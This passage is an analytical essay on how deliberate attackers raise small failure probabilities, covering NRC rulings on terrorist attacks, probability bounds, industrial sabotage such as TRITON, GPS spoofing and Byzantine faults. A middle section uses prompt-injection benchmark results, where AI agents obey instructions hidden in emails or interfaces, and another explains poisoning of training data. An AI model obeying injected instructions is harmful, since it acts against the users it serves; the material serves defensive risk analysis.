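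Other parts of the commissioners' reasoning are less consistent. They wrote that even a qualitative assessment of the likelihood would be highly speculative, but then offered one. They guessed that the probability was "minuscule", because airports and cockpits had become more secure, the site was remote, the casks were strong, and terrorists would find other targets more inviting. These reasons are sensible, but if terrorists compare targets by how remote and well built they are, the threat to a site depends partly on the site. It is then harder to argue that the threat is independent of the decision to license the site.

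In the licensing case, lawyers and experts spent 16 days on whether the casks would survive an accidental crash, because its estimated probability was over four in a million per year. The proceeding never examined the consequences of a deliberate crash, which had no probability estimate, although the NRC was studying airliner crashes separately.

### Two courts

The commissioners relied on the same four reasons in 2003 when they rejected a challenge to a planned storage site at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the court found all four unreasonable as grounds for refusing to consider attacks at all.

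They held that an agency does not need to put a number on the probability of an attack to study how it might happen, where a site is vulnerable and what the site might release. The NRC already did this in other contexts. Since 1977 it had required reactors to have security plans against a design-basis threat, a specified attack that a facility must be able to withstand however likely that attack is. In 1983 it had proposed using numerical or qualitative expert judgment for accident causes with little data, including sabotage and earthquakes.

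The judges also doubted that the probability was impossible to estimate, but their evidence for this was weaker. They cited the government's national terrorism alert system and a commercial index of terrorism risk. Both rate the danger in general terms, which does not show that anyone can estimate the chance of an attack on one storage site. The ruling did not depend on this point, because the judges had already held that a precise number was unnecessary.

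The judges applied a different test from causation, asking whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could ignore it. The challengers had argued that the new storage site would be a prime target and would make an attack on Diablo Canyon more likely, and the commissioners had not answered that argument. The judges found it hard to see how the NRC could call attacks too speculative to consider while carrying out a "top to bottom" security review because of them.

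They pointed out that the group wanted a study of the range of likely effects of an attack, which is different from a worst-case analysis. They answered the concern about secrecy by citing a Supreme Court case in which the Navy had to do an environmental review even though it could not publish the results. The NRC could change its procedures to protect sensitive information, but it could not skip the review.

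The Ninth Circuit rejected the group's separate claims under the Atomic Energy Act. It sent the environmental review back to the NRC but did not say what the agency should conclude, or whether an attack would do serious harm.

In 2009 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, came to the opposite conclusion. The state had asked for a study of an aircraft attack before the NRC renewed the license of the Oyster Creek reactor. The court held that renewing a license does not cause an attack in the sense NEPA requires, since a terrorist would have to act and the government agencies responsible for stopping terrorists would have to fail. It also noted that the NRC had already considered sabotage in a general study of license renewals. In 1989 the same court had let the NRC leave out sabotage because the challengers had offered no way to analyze the risk, but its 2009 reasoning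 on causation would apply even if such a method existed.

The courts therefore disagreed mainly about responsibility. If an agency licenses a target and somebody else attacks it, a judge has to decide whether the attack counts as an effect of the license, and better risk analysis would not settle that question.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to limit its environmental reviews to effects within its legal authority. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026), the proposal would exclude effects that come at the end of a long causal chain or that the agency cannot prevent. The NRC could use that wording to leave out terrorist attacks, but opponents could argue that attacks fall within its authority, which includes the "common defense and security".

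### Assuming the crash

In June 2009 the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.150, on aircraft impacts. Applicants for new power reactors must assess what the impact of a large commercial aircraft would do to their design, including its core cooling, containment and spent fuel cooling, according to *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The rule avoids the problem of probability because applicants do not estimate how likely the impact is.

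The rule removes the first three factors from the fuel pool calculation. Engineers must assume that a large plane hits and work out what happens next. Utah had asked for something similar in 2002, but the commissioners objected that assuming an attack would turn the analysis into guesswork. Utah wanted a public account of the harm a site might cause, whereas the rule is meant to make designers build in protection during the design stage.

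The rule covers only new power reactors, so a storage site like the one in Skull Valley falls outside it. Applicants do not have to send the NRC the assessment itself, only a description of the relevant design features and how they meet the requirements. The NRC also classed the rule as a safety measure beyond what it considers necessary for adequate protection of the public.

That classification made the requirement easier to remove. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to put expiry dates on many of its regulations, and in December the agency included this one. It withdrew that change in January 2026 after critical public comments, then went ahead in April. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) sets the requirement to lapse on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it by up to five years. Before that date, the agency has to ask the public about the requirement's costs and benefits.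 Part 53, a newer set of licensing regulations, already leaves the requirement out.

One of the NRC's several reasons was that a deliberate airliner crash had become "significantly less likely". It cited better airport security and stronger cockpit doors since 2009. Both measures probably do reduce the risk. But the commissioners had already cited better passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors in 2002, seven years before the NRC adopted the rule. They also said then that no one could assess the likelihood of such an attack with confidence, and the agency described no new method for doing so in 2026.

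Its argument about cost is more substantial. In 2009 the NRC expected the rule to apply mainly to large reactors, whose heavy containment buildings already offered considerable protection, so the main expense was the assessment. Many newer designs are smaller and may not need such a building, because they are less likely to release radioactive material in an accident. Protecting them against an airliner could cost far more. The NRC acknowledged that these designs may have less built-in protection, but argued that their passive safety features and smaller size at least partly make up for it. Passive safety features may help whatever causes the damage, as long as they still work after the impact. Smaller size helps more against accidental crashes, as it did in Skull Valley, than against deliberate ones, although a small target is also harder to aim at.

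Comparing these costs with the benefits requires the missing probability. In 2009 the NRC estimated the rule's costs in dollars but not its benefits, and judged that better knowledge of how a crash would affect new reactors was worth the expense. It now expects to find that the rule is not worth its cost, and has promised a full analysis before it removes the rule.

If the rule lapses, reactor owners will still have to plan for large fires and explosions, including those caused by aircraft. The NRC considers these plans necessary for adequate protection, but they mainly cover the response after an impact. Applicants will also still have to assess aircraft accidents to decide whether the design must withstand them. However, the NRC accepts that designers of some new reactors would no longer have to account for a deliberate airliner crash.

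## How far can partial influence raise a small probability of failure?

A pilot with complete control over speed and angle could ignore the odds that the Skull Valley judges relied on, but most attackers have less control. They can shift some probabilities, retry a few times or alter part of a system, and probability theory gives limits on how much each of these can achieve.

Let e be the probability that chance alone puts a system in its failure set. In most of the examples below, e is one in a million.

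### Limits on the whole distribution

An attacker who can bring about any condition can raise the probability of failure from e to 1 if some condition causes failure and the attacker can find it. The size of e then affects only how hard that condition is to find. An attacker who tests random conditions on a private copy of the system needs about a million tests to find a one-in-a-million failure, and at 1,000 tests a second, that takes about 17 minutes. A system protected by a secret 128-bit key also fails if an attacker guesses the key, but an attacker trying a trillion keys a second would need billions of billions of years to find it.

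Suppose the attacker can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most c. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the failing outcomes, so it can rise from e to at most c × e. With c = 10, a one-in-a-million probability of failure becomes at most one in 100,000.

An analyst can sometimes work out c from the attacker's situation. An attacker who waits for the best tenth of days can make any kind of day at most ten times as likely. One who picks from N random candidates can make any kind of candidate at most N times as likely. The NSA may have had about a billion options when it generated its seeds, so a weakness affecting one curve in a million billion would have had at most a one-in-a-million chance of getting into the standard.

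Another way to bound an attacker's influence is by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the attacker can move the distribution by at most d, the probability of failure is at most e + d, because failure is one of those events. An attacker with complete control on a fraction d of occasions gets very close to this limit. For example, bribing a technician who works one shift in a hundred gives d = 0.01, which makes a one-in-a-million failure about 10,000 times as likely.

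| Limit on the attacker | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million failure |
| --- | --- |
| No outcome more than 10 times as likely | 0.00001 |
| Distribution moves by at most 0.01 | 0.010001 |
| No limit, and the attacker can find a failing condition | 1 |

A limit of c = 10 is a thousand times tighter here than a limit of d = 0.01, although it sounds looser. Ordinary safety work also still helps under this limit, since halving e halves the bound. With the bribed technician, halving e makes almost no difference because nearly all the risk comes from one shift in a hundred, so the defender would do better to check who is on duty.

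### Repeated attempts

An attacker who makes n independent tries, each with probability e, fails every time with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n.

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. If the chance per try, e, is very small, the chance of at least one success in n tries is close to n × e and never exceeds it. A thousand tries at a one-in-a-million failure therefore have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it.

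The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that five of a hundred doors open to any key and the other 95 open to none. A burglar who picks a door at random and tries one key gets in 5% of the time. Trying a hundred keys on that door doesn't improve his chances, because if the first key fails, the rest will too.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
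| 5% for every target | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% for half the targets, 0 for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% for one target in twenty, 0 for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When targets differ in vulnerability, their average chance of surviving n tries is at least as high as it would be if they all had the average vulnerability. This is because a target with vulnerability p survives n tries with probability (1 − p)^n, which is a convex function of p. Early attempts eliminate the weak targets, so a target that has withstood fifty attempts is probably a strong one.

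This protects the defender only while the attacker is limited to one target. A burglar who moves to a new random door after each failure again has an independent 5% chance on each try, and so a 99.4% chance of getting in within a hundred tries.

### Testing the formula on AI systems

AI developers have published some of the best data on repeated attempts. The data are on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys it.

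The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6% of cases, fairly close to the formula's 38%. With a hundred attempts, the figure was 63%, far below the formula's 99.2%.

A simple mixture of targets fits all three figures. If 63% of targets are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of failure per attempt, and the other 37% never fail, then an attacker succeeds against 4.7% of targets with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so this doesn't establish that there are exactly two kinds of target, but it shows how little variation between targets is needed to explain the gap.

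Later models show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attacks had a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 covers three Anthropic models from 2026.

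| Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success within all attempts | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The models faced different tests, so the table doesn't rank them. The formula's prediction is higher than the observed rate in every row, though rounding explains part of the gap in the last row. Five of 7,124 attacks on Fable 5.1 worked, or 0.07%, and starting from that figure the formula gives almost exactly the observed 1.0%. With only five successes, a difference would have been hard to detect.

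Anthropic also reports results by scenario, which show the unevenness directly. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer's graphical interface. Against Opus 5, five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of all five successes falling in the same one would have been about 1 in 38,000.

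In 40 coding scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost always include a success, but the attacker succeeded at least once in only 27 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts and at least once in every scenario, including the 13 where the first attacker had always failed. The first test could not have shown whether those 13 were safe from a stronger attacker.

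A safeguard can therefore look much better per attempt than over a campaign. Anthropic's filter inspects material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. With the filter on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell by four fifths, to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

These tests favored the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the tests. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Another safety filter sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the figures describe a combination of models.

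Detection can matter more than the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability e, and each failure has a probability q of getting the attacker caught. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

e / (1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (e) and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to capture (q), an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are caught has a 51% chance of succeeding. If half of all failures lead to capture, that chance falls to 9.5%, even though each attempt is no harder.

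### Small changes to many inputs

Attackers sometimes start from an ordinary situation and alter part of it. The amount they must alter depends on how far ordinary situations are from the failure set, and for systems with many independent inputs that distance is surprisingly small.

Tossing 10,000 fair coins gives 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A system that fails when at least 5,238 coins show heads has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But if 5,000 coins land heads, an attacker who can see the coins and turn them over can cause a failure by turning only 238, or 2.4% of them. Turning 354 is enough 99% of the time.

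Concentration of measure means that when many independent inputs each have a small effect, nearly all outcomes lie within a few hundred changes of any set that has a reasonable probability. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed that if a machine-learning classifier's inputs come from a concentrated distribution, and it makes even a modest share of errors by chance, small changes can turn almost any input into one it misclassifies.

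The result holds for every failure set, including those not defined by a simple rule such as the number of heads. The derivation is only a few lines long.

Let there be n independent inputs. For each situation x, let D(x) be the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to change to reach the failure set. If x is already a failure, D(x) is 0. Changing one input can't change D by more than 1. For any function with that property, McDiarmid's inequality limits how often it strays from its average m:

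P(D ≤ m − b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n) and P(D ≥ m + b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n).

Start with the lower tail and set b = m. The event D ≤ 0 is failure itself, which has probability e, so e ≤ exp(−2m²/n). Rearranging gives

m ≤ √(n ln(1/e) / 2).

With n = 10,000 and an accident rate e of one in a million, the average distance m to the failure set is at most 262.8. This follows from the accident rate alone, because if the average distance were greater, failure would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

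Now use the upper tail to cover 99% of starting points. Setting exp(−2b²/n) equal to 0.01 gives b = √(n ln(100) / 2), or 151.7. From at least 99% of starting points, then, an attacker can reach failure by changing fewer than

262.8 + 151.7 ≈ 415

of the 10,000 inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues also quote a bound due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which gives 430 for the same case.

| Number of inputs | Changes that suffice if e is one in a million | Changes that suffice if e is one in a trillion |
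| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 414 | 523 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,145 | 5,234 |

The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the share of inputs that an attacker has to change shrinks, from 41% to 4% to 0.4% in the middle column. Making accidents a million times rarer raises the number of changes needed by only about a quarter, so a designer who makes e tiny gains very little protection against this kind of attacker.

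These figures are all upper limits. Some systems fail after a single change. For example, one input might have a one-in-a-million chance of taking a value that causes failure by itself.

Among other things, the theorem doesn't address how hard it is to find the right changes. There are an enormous number of ways to pick 414 inputs out of 10,000, and McDiarmid's inequality shows only that a suitable choice exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly fills this gap with attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. This holds as long as the failure probability is at least one over some fixed power of that number. Such attacks avoid some hopelessly long searches, but they can still need more computing power than an attacker has.

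The attacker also has to see the starting situation and be able to change whichever inputs the search picks. If failure also requires a certain value of a variable the attacker can't affect, like the storm in the two-pump example, changing the other inputs will not be enough, however many are changed.

Independence is essential too. If 10,000 coins always landed the same way, all heads would have a probability of one half, but an attacker who started from all tails would have to turn over every coin. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated enough for their theorem to apply. Counting the altered inputs also ignores how much each one changes. An attacker can move each altered input anywhere in its range, and a defender might immediately notice 400 wildly wrong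 sensor readings.

The same mathematics applies to the data used to train a machine learning system. Suppose a training set contains a million independently drawn examples, and one set in a million would by chance produce a system with some particular flaw. By the formula above, an attacker could produce the flaw from 99% of training sets by replacing fewer than 4,146 examples. The replacements can all be correctly labeled, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the tampering. The attacker must know the entire training set before choosing what to replace. Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks in which the attacker had to decide on each example as it arrived, and which raised the error only in proportion to the share of data changed.

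### Control of a few inputs

An attacker who has to pick the inputs in advance has a harder job. In the example with 10,000 coins, if the attacker wants a majority of heads, fixing 100 coins at heads raises the average number of heads by only 50, because about half of them would have landed heads anyway. That is still one standard deviation, so the attacker gets a majority about 84% of the time. Fixing 200 coins raises that probability to about 98%.

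For a rare failure, the attacker needs more coins, but the risk multiplies much faster.

| Coins fixed at heads | Chance of more than 5,000 heads | Chance of at least 5,238 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 50% | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 84% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 200 | 98% | 1 in 370 |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 60% |

Controlling 1% of the coins makes the rare failure about 80 times as likely, and controlling 2% makes it more than 2,500 times as likely.

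Someone who sees the coins first needs to control only about half as many. Looking at all 10,000 and then turning 100 tails into heads wins the majority vote 98% of the time, the same as setting 200 coins to heads without looking.

Majority voting is only one way of combining inputs, and a designer might hope to find a rule that no small group can control. In 1988 the mathematicians Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that there is a limit to this. Define an input's influence as the probability that it decides the outcome when all the other inputs are random. Take any rule that turns n fair coins into a yes or a no, and let p be the probability of a yes. Their theorem is that at least one coin has an influence of at least

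K × p(1 − p) × (log n) / n,

where K is a fixed positive constant. A much easier argument gives a similar bound without the factor of log n.

That factor matters when an attacker controls a coalition of coins. The attacker can take over the most influential coin, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on. If p is not close to zero to begin with, a coalition of size proportional to n / log n can bring about a yes nearly every time, as long as the attacker can set its coins after seeing the others. As n grows, that coalition becomes a vanishing share of the coins, so for large enough n, no such rule can withstand every coalition of, say, 1% of them.

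The share shrinks slowly, though, and only halves between 10,000 coins and 100 million. With majority voting, the share needed for a 98% chance of winning falls a hundredfold over the same range, from 2% to 0.02%. Miklós Ajtai and Linial later found better rules than majority voting, which withstand coalitions on the order of n / (log n)², almost as large as the theorem allows. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so a designer can't use it to calculate how many of 10,000 particular sensors an attacker would need.

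### A slight bias in every input

An attacker may be able to influence all the inputs slightly instead of controlling a few completely. Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied this case in 1986. In a Santha-Vazirani source, as it is now called, each bit's probability of being 1 lies between ½ − δ and ½ + δ, whatever the earlier bits were. *Device Independent Random Number Generation* (2015) explains that the attacker can choose a different bias for each bit after seeing all the earlier bits.

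Santha and Vazirani proved that a defender can't remove the bias by combining many bits from a single source of this kind into one. For every function that turns the bits into one output bit, some attacker within the limits can make the output at least as biased as the individual inputs. *Santha-Vazirani sources, deterministic condensers and very strong extractors* (2019) uses the term "deterministic extractor" for a function that would remove nearly all the bias, so the theorem means that these sources have no deterministic extractor.

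The result follows from a short argument about probabilities:

1. Take any function of n bits. At least one of its two output values, say 1, comes from at least half of the possible input strings. Pick exactly half of all strings, all of them giving the output 1.
2. Multiply the probability of each picked string by 1 + 2δ and that of every other string by 1 − 2δ. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the output is now 1 with a probability of at least ½ + δ.
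3. Check that this attacker has stayed within the limits. The probabilities of any two strings differ by at most the ratio (1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ). After any sequence of earlier bits, the same ratio therefore limits how much likelier one value of the next bit can be than the other. Neither value can have a probability above ½ + δ.

With δ = 0.01, this attacker makes no string more than 1.02 times as likely as before, but can still raise an even chance to 51% for any function the defender chooses. A defender would need about 10,000 tosses to tell a 51% coin from a fair one with reasonable confidence.

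Parity, meaning whether the number of heads is odd or even, shows how an attacker who reacts differs from a faulty coin. If 100 independent coins each land heads 51% of the time, the chance of an even number of heads is 50% to more than a hundred decimal places. But if an attacker watches the first 99 tosses and then biases the last coin to land the helpful way 51% of the time, the attacker gets the desired parity 51% of the time.

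For parity, 51% is also the worst that can happen under this limit. Majority voting does far worse, because if each of 10,000 coins has a 51% chance of landing heads, heads wins about 98% of the time, roughly as often as if the attacker had fixed 200 of the coins. But someone who fully controls the last coin can decide the parity every time, while one coin almost never decides a majority vote. A designer therefore needs to know whether the likely attacker can influence every input slightly or control some inputs completely.

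The effect of a slight bias on a rare failure also depends on how many inputs contribute to it. Suppose a failure requires 20 coins all to land heads, which happens about once in a million times. If each coin has a 51% chance of heads, the failure becomes about one and a half times as likely. A failure that requires at least 5,238 heads from 10,000 coins is also about a one-in-a-million event with fair coins, but the same bias makes it nearly 3,000 times as likely.

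*Device Independent Random Number Generation* notes that biased bits from a single Santha-Vazirani source are good enough to run a class of randomized algorithms, although even a slight bias makes them unsuitable for many cryptographic purposes. To get nearly unbiased bits, a defender has to combine the source with something independent of it, which can be another weak source or a short string of truly random bits. This method fails if an attacker can make the second source depend on the first.

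## Why can independent safeguards fail together under attack?

Safeguards, like combined sources of randomness, protect much less if an attacker can make one depend on another. Engineers protect plants and aircraft with several layers of safeguards, any one of which should stop an accident. They multiply the layers' failure probabilities to calculate the accident rate, which comes out very low.

### Three layers of protection

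Suppose the cooling of a chemical reactor fails once in ten years on average. Three layers can each prevent an explosion: an alarm that alerts an operator, an automatic system that slows the reaction, and an automatic shutdown. If each fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year,

or once in ten million years.

An attacker who disables one layer beforehand raises that layer's probability of failure from 0.01 to 1. The sabotage may go unnoticed because the plant doesn't need that layer until the cooling fails.

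| Layers the attacker has disabled | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0000001 | 10 million years |
| One | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Two | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| All three | 0.1 | 10 years |

An attacker who can also stop the cooling doesn't have to wait for it to fail.

If all three layers run on the same computer network, a single break-in can take the plant from the top row to the bottom one. Let r be the probability that an attacker controls the network when the cooling fails. The accident rate is then

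0.1 × (r + (1 − r) × 0.000001).

Even if r is one in a million, the rate doubles. If r is one in 10,000, accidents become about a hundred times as frequent. A fourth layer on the same network would then lower the rate by only about 1%.

A common-cause failure such as a fire has the same effect on the formula, but analysts can roughly estimate r from fire records. For a break-in, r depends on whether somebody wants to get into this particular plant and how skilled they are at breaking in.

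### From cut sets to targets

A saboteur could use a plant's list of cut sets to choose targets. Accident analysts rank the cut sets by probability, but a saboteur would care more about which components are easy to reach.

Defenders can use the list in the same way. Sandia National Laboratories (2008), a US government research center, described a method for finding the areas of a nuclear plant that need the most protection. Analysts base much of their sabotage model on the plant's existing PRA. They replace each failure with the area where a person could cause it, so the cut sets become "target sets", the combinations of areas that an attacker would have to visit.

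The emergency coolant system in the NRC's training course has seven minimal cut sets. Suppose its tank and manual valve stand in a yard, each pump shares a room with its own check valve, and the three motor-operated valves share a valve room. The seven cut sets then reduce to three target sets: the yard, the valve room, and the two pump rooms together. Losing all three motor-operated valves by chance takes three failures, but a saboteur needs to enter only one room. To block every target set, the plant has to protect the yard, the valve room, and either pump room.

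The sabotage model contains no failure probabilities, so analysts can't use the accident model's shortcuts. An accident analyst can reasonably drop a combination of four unlikely failures, but a sabotage analyst has to keep it, particularly if all four components are in the same room. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets* (2024) gives governments guidance on this kind of analysis.

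### TRITON

In 2017, an attacker reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East over a computer network. Such plants use ordinary control computers to run the process and a separate safety instrumented system to shut it down if conditions become dangerous, such as when pressure is too high. The security company Nozomi Networks describes these safety systems as the last line of automated defense against equipment failure and catastrophic accidents.

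FireEye, another security company, found that the attacker got remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, then reprogrammed the controllers with malware that FireEye named TRITON (quoted in CircleID, 2017). During the attack, some controllers went into a failed safe state and automatically shut down the process, which led the plant's owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attacker probably caused the shutdown by mistake while working towards the ability to cause physical damage.

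The attack violated the assumption that trouble elsewhere in the plant's computers could not spread to the safety system. A broken sensor in the control system is very unlikely to rewrite the safety controllers' program, so the two systems count as separate layers of protection against accidents. But an intruder who can reach both can push the process into a dangerous state and also stop the safety system from responding.

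For redundancy, each controller ran the same program on three processors and compared the results, which protects against a random fault in one of them. Reprogramming can change all three at once. The comparison still helped in this case. FireEye found that the shutdown began when the program copies on the redundant processors failed a validation check. If the attacker had made the change without errors, the copies would have matched and passed the check.

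After the TRITON attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants not to connect laptops to the safety network if they also connect to other networks, unless the laptops are cleaned first. It also recommended an alarm that sounds whenever a controller's key switch is in program mode, and that staff remove the key and lock it away. A remote attacker can't turn a physical key, but the switch offers no protection if staff leave it in program mode, as they had at the plant that was attacked.

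### One false position, many instruments

Aircraft find their position with satellite navigation systems such as GPS. The receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts that time into a distance. It must solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs at least four satellites.

A fifth satellite makes a check possible. For a satellite at position sᵢ, the measured distance is

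ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + b + noise,

where x is the receiver's position and b is the clock error expressed as a distance. The receiver finds the x and b that fit all five measurements best. If one satellite is faulty, no position fits well, and the receiver warns the crew. With six satellites it can usually identify the faulty one and ignore it. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

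The check works because satellites rarely fail together, and because several faulty satellites would almost never agree on the same wrong place. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that do agree. If the attacker picks a false position x′ and sends matching signals for every satellite, all the equations fit perfectly at x′ and the receiver gives no warning. The FAA (2015), the US aviation regulator, told an industry committee that spoofing could put a wrong position on pilots' displays without warning and that RAIM was only partly effective against it. The check may still catch an attack in which some real signals get through.

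Other instruments then use the false position. Boeing engineers have observed wrong times and dates, false terrain alarms, erroneous weather displays, invalid messages to air traffic control and the loss of some automatic landing functions (Boeing, 2026). The terrain alarm is supposed to protect a crew that has mistaken its position, but if it uses the same receiver as the map, one false signal can make both wrong. The alarm may then sound when the aircraft is safe or fail to sound when it is in danger.

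False alarms can also lead people to disable a safeguard themselves. A commercial pilot told CNN that crews sometimes have to switch off terrain warnings to silence them (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). That removes a layer of protection, which may stay off for some time. The FAA's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) warns that the effects of spoofing can continue after the false signals stop.

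Interference with aviation has become common. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming, which drowns out the real signals, were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher. These reports depend on crews filing them, but data recorded automatically by aircraft also show a rise. According to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 times in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and barely higher than the 56.1 for 2024. Not all of these losses were deliberate, since solar storms and faulty transmitters can also cause them. The counts also miss much of the spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may appear to have a good signal, and IATA is still developing a way to record spoofing automatically.

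A researcher told Hunt that interference was affecting about 900 flights a day in April 2026. Most of it comes from armed forces trying to disrupt drones and missiles, so airliners are usually not the intended targets. Someone trying to crash an airliner could choose the false position and its timing more carefully.

So far, GPS interference has caused far more disruption than accidents. Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, close to the five-year average of 1.27, and IATA says backup systems keep flights safe when interference occurs. In November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for around twenty minutes, probably because of jamming. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that seven flights bound for Amsterdam Schiphol told controllers about the problem, and all landed safely using other systems.

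### Stopped computers and false messages

A system needs more redundancy when its failed parts may give false information than when they simply stop working. Suppose a group of computers has to agree on one decision, such as whether to open a valve, and up to f of them may fail. The group needs 2f + 1 members if failed computers simply stop, but 3f + 1 if they may send false messages, including different ones to different computers. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named failures with false messages Byzantine faults in 1982, after an imaginary Byzantine army with traitors among its generals.

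Both numbers apply when messages may arrive late by an unknown amount, so that the others can't tell a stopped computer from a slow one. They follow from a short argument:

1. A computer can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f may never come.
2. Two groups of n − f computers have at least n − 2f members in common. If the groups are not to reach opposite decisions, some shared member has to keep them consistent.
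3. When failed computers only stop, one shared member is enough, so n − 2f must be at least 1. This gives n = 2f + 1.
4. When computers may send false messages, up to f of the shared members may tell each group something different. At least f + 1 members must be shared, so that one of them is honest. This gives n = 3f + 1.

| Failures to tolerate | Computers needed if failed ones stop | Computers needed if failed ones send false messages |
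| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 21 | 31 |

With three computers and one traitor, for example, the traitor can tell one honest computer to open the valve and the other to keep it shut. If messages between the honest computers are slow, each counts two votes out of three, but for opposite decisions.

The requirements change if every message arrives within a known time. If failed computers merely stop, f + 1 computers are enough, because the others can tell which ones have stopped. If failed computers can send false messages, the group still needs 3f + 1 when messages are unsigned. With digital signatures that nobody can forge, it needs 2f + 1 or fewer, depending on the task.

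All these formulas assume a limit on the number of failures, and an attacker may be able to exceed it. For example, a system of seven computers can tolerate two that send false messages. If each computer independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that three or more go wrong together is about 1 in 29,000. But if all seven run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may be able to take over all of them, and adding more computers running that software won't help.

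### Random and chosen errors in codes

The effect of letting an attacker choose the errors is easiest to measure in error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A code's rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, so at a rate of 0.5 the sender transmits two bits for each message bit.

Suppose noise flips each transmitted bit with a probability of 11%, independently of the others. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication shows that a code can correct nearly all such damage at any rate below 1 − H(0.11), where

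H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The limit comes to 0.50008, so a rate of 0.5 is just achievable, although only with extremely long blocks of bits.

Now suppose an attacker sees the whole transmission and can flip any 11% of its bits, and the receiver must recover the message every time. Each message has its own string of bits, called a codeword. If two codewords differ in 22% of their positions or fewer, the attacker can flip half of the differing bits and produce a string equally close to both. The receiver then can't tell which one the sender meant. A code that guarantees correction therefore needs every pair of codewords to differ in more than 22% of positions.

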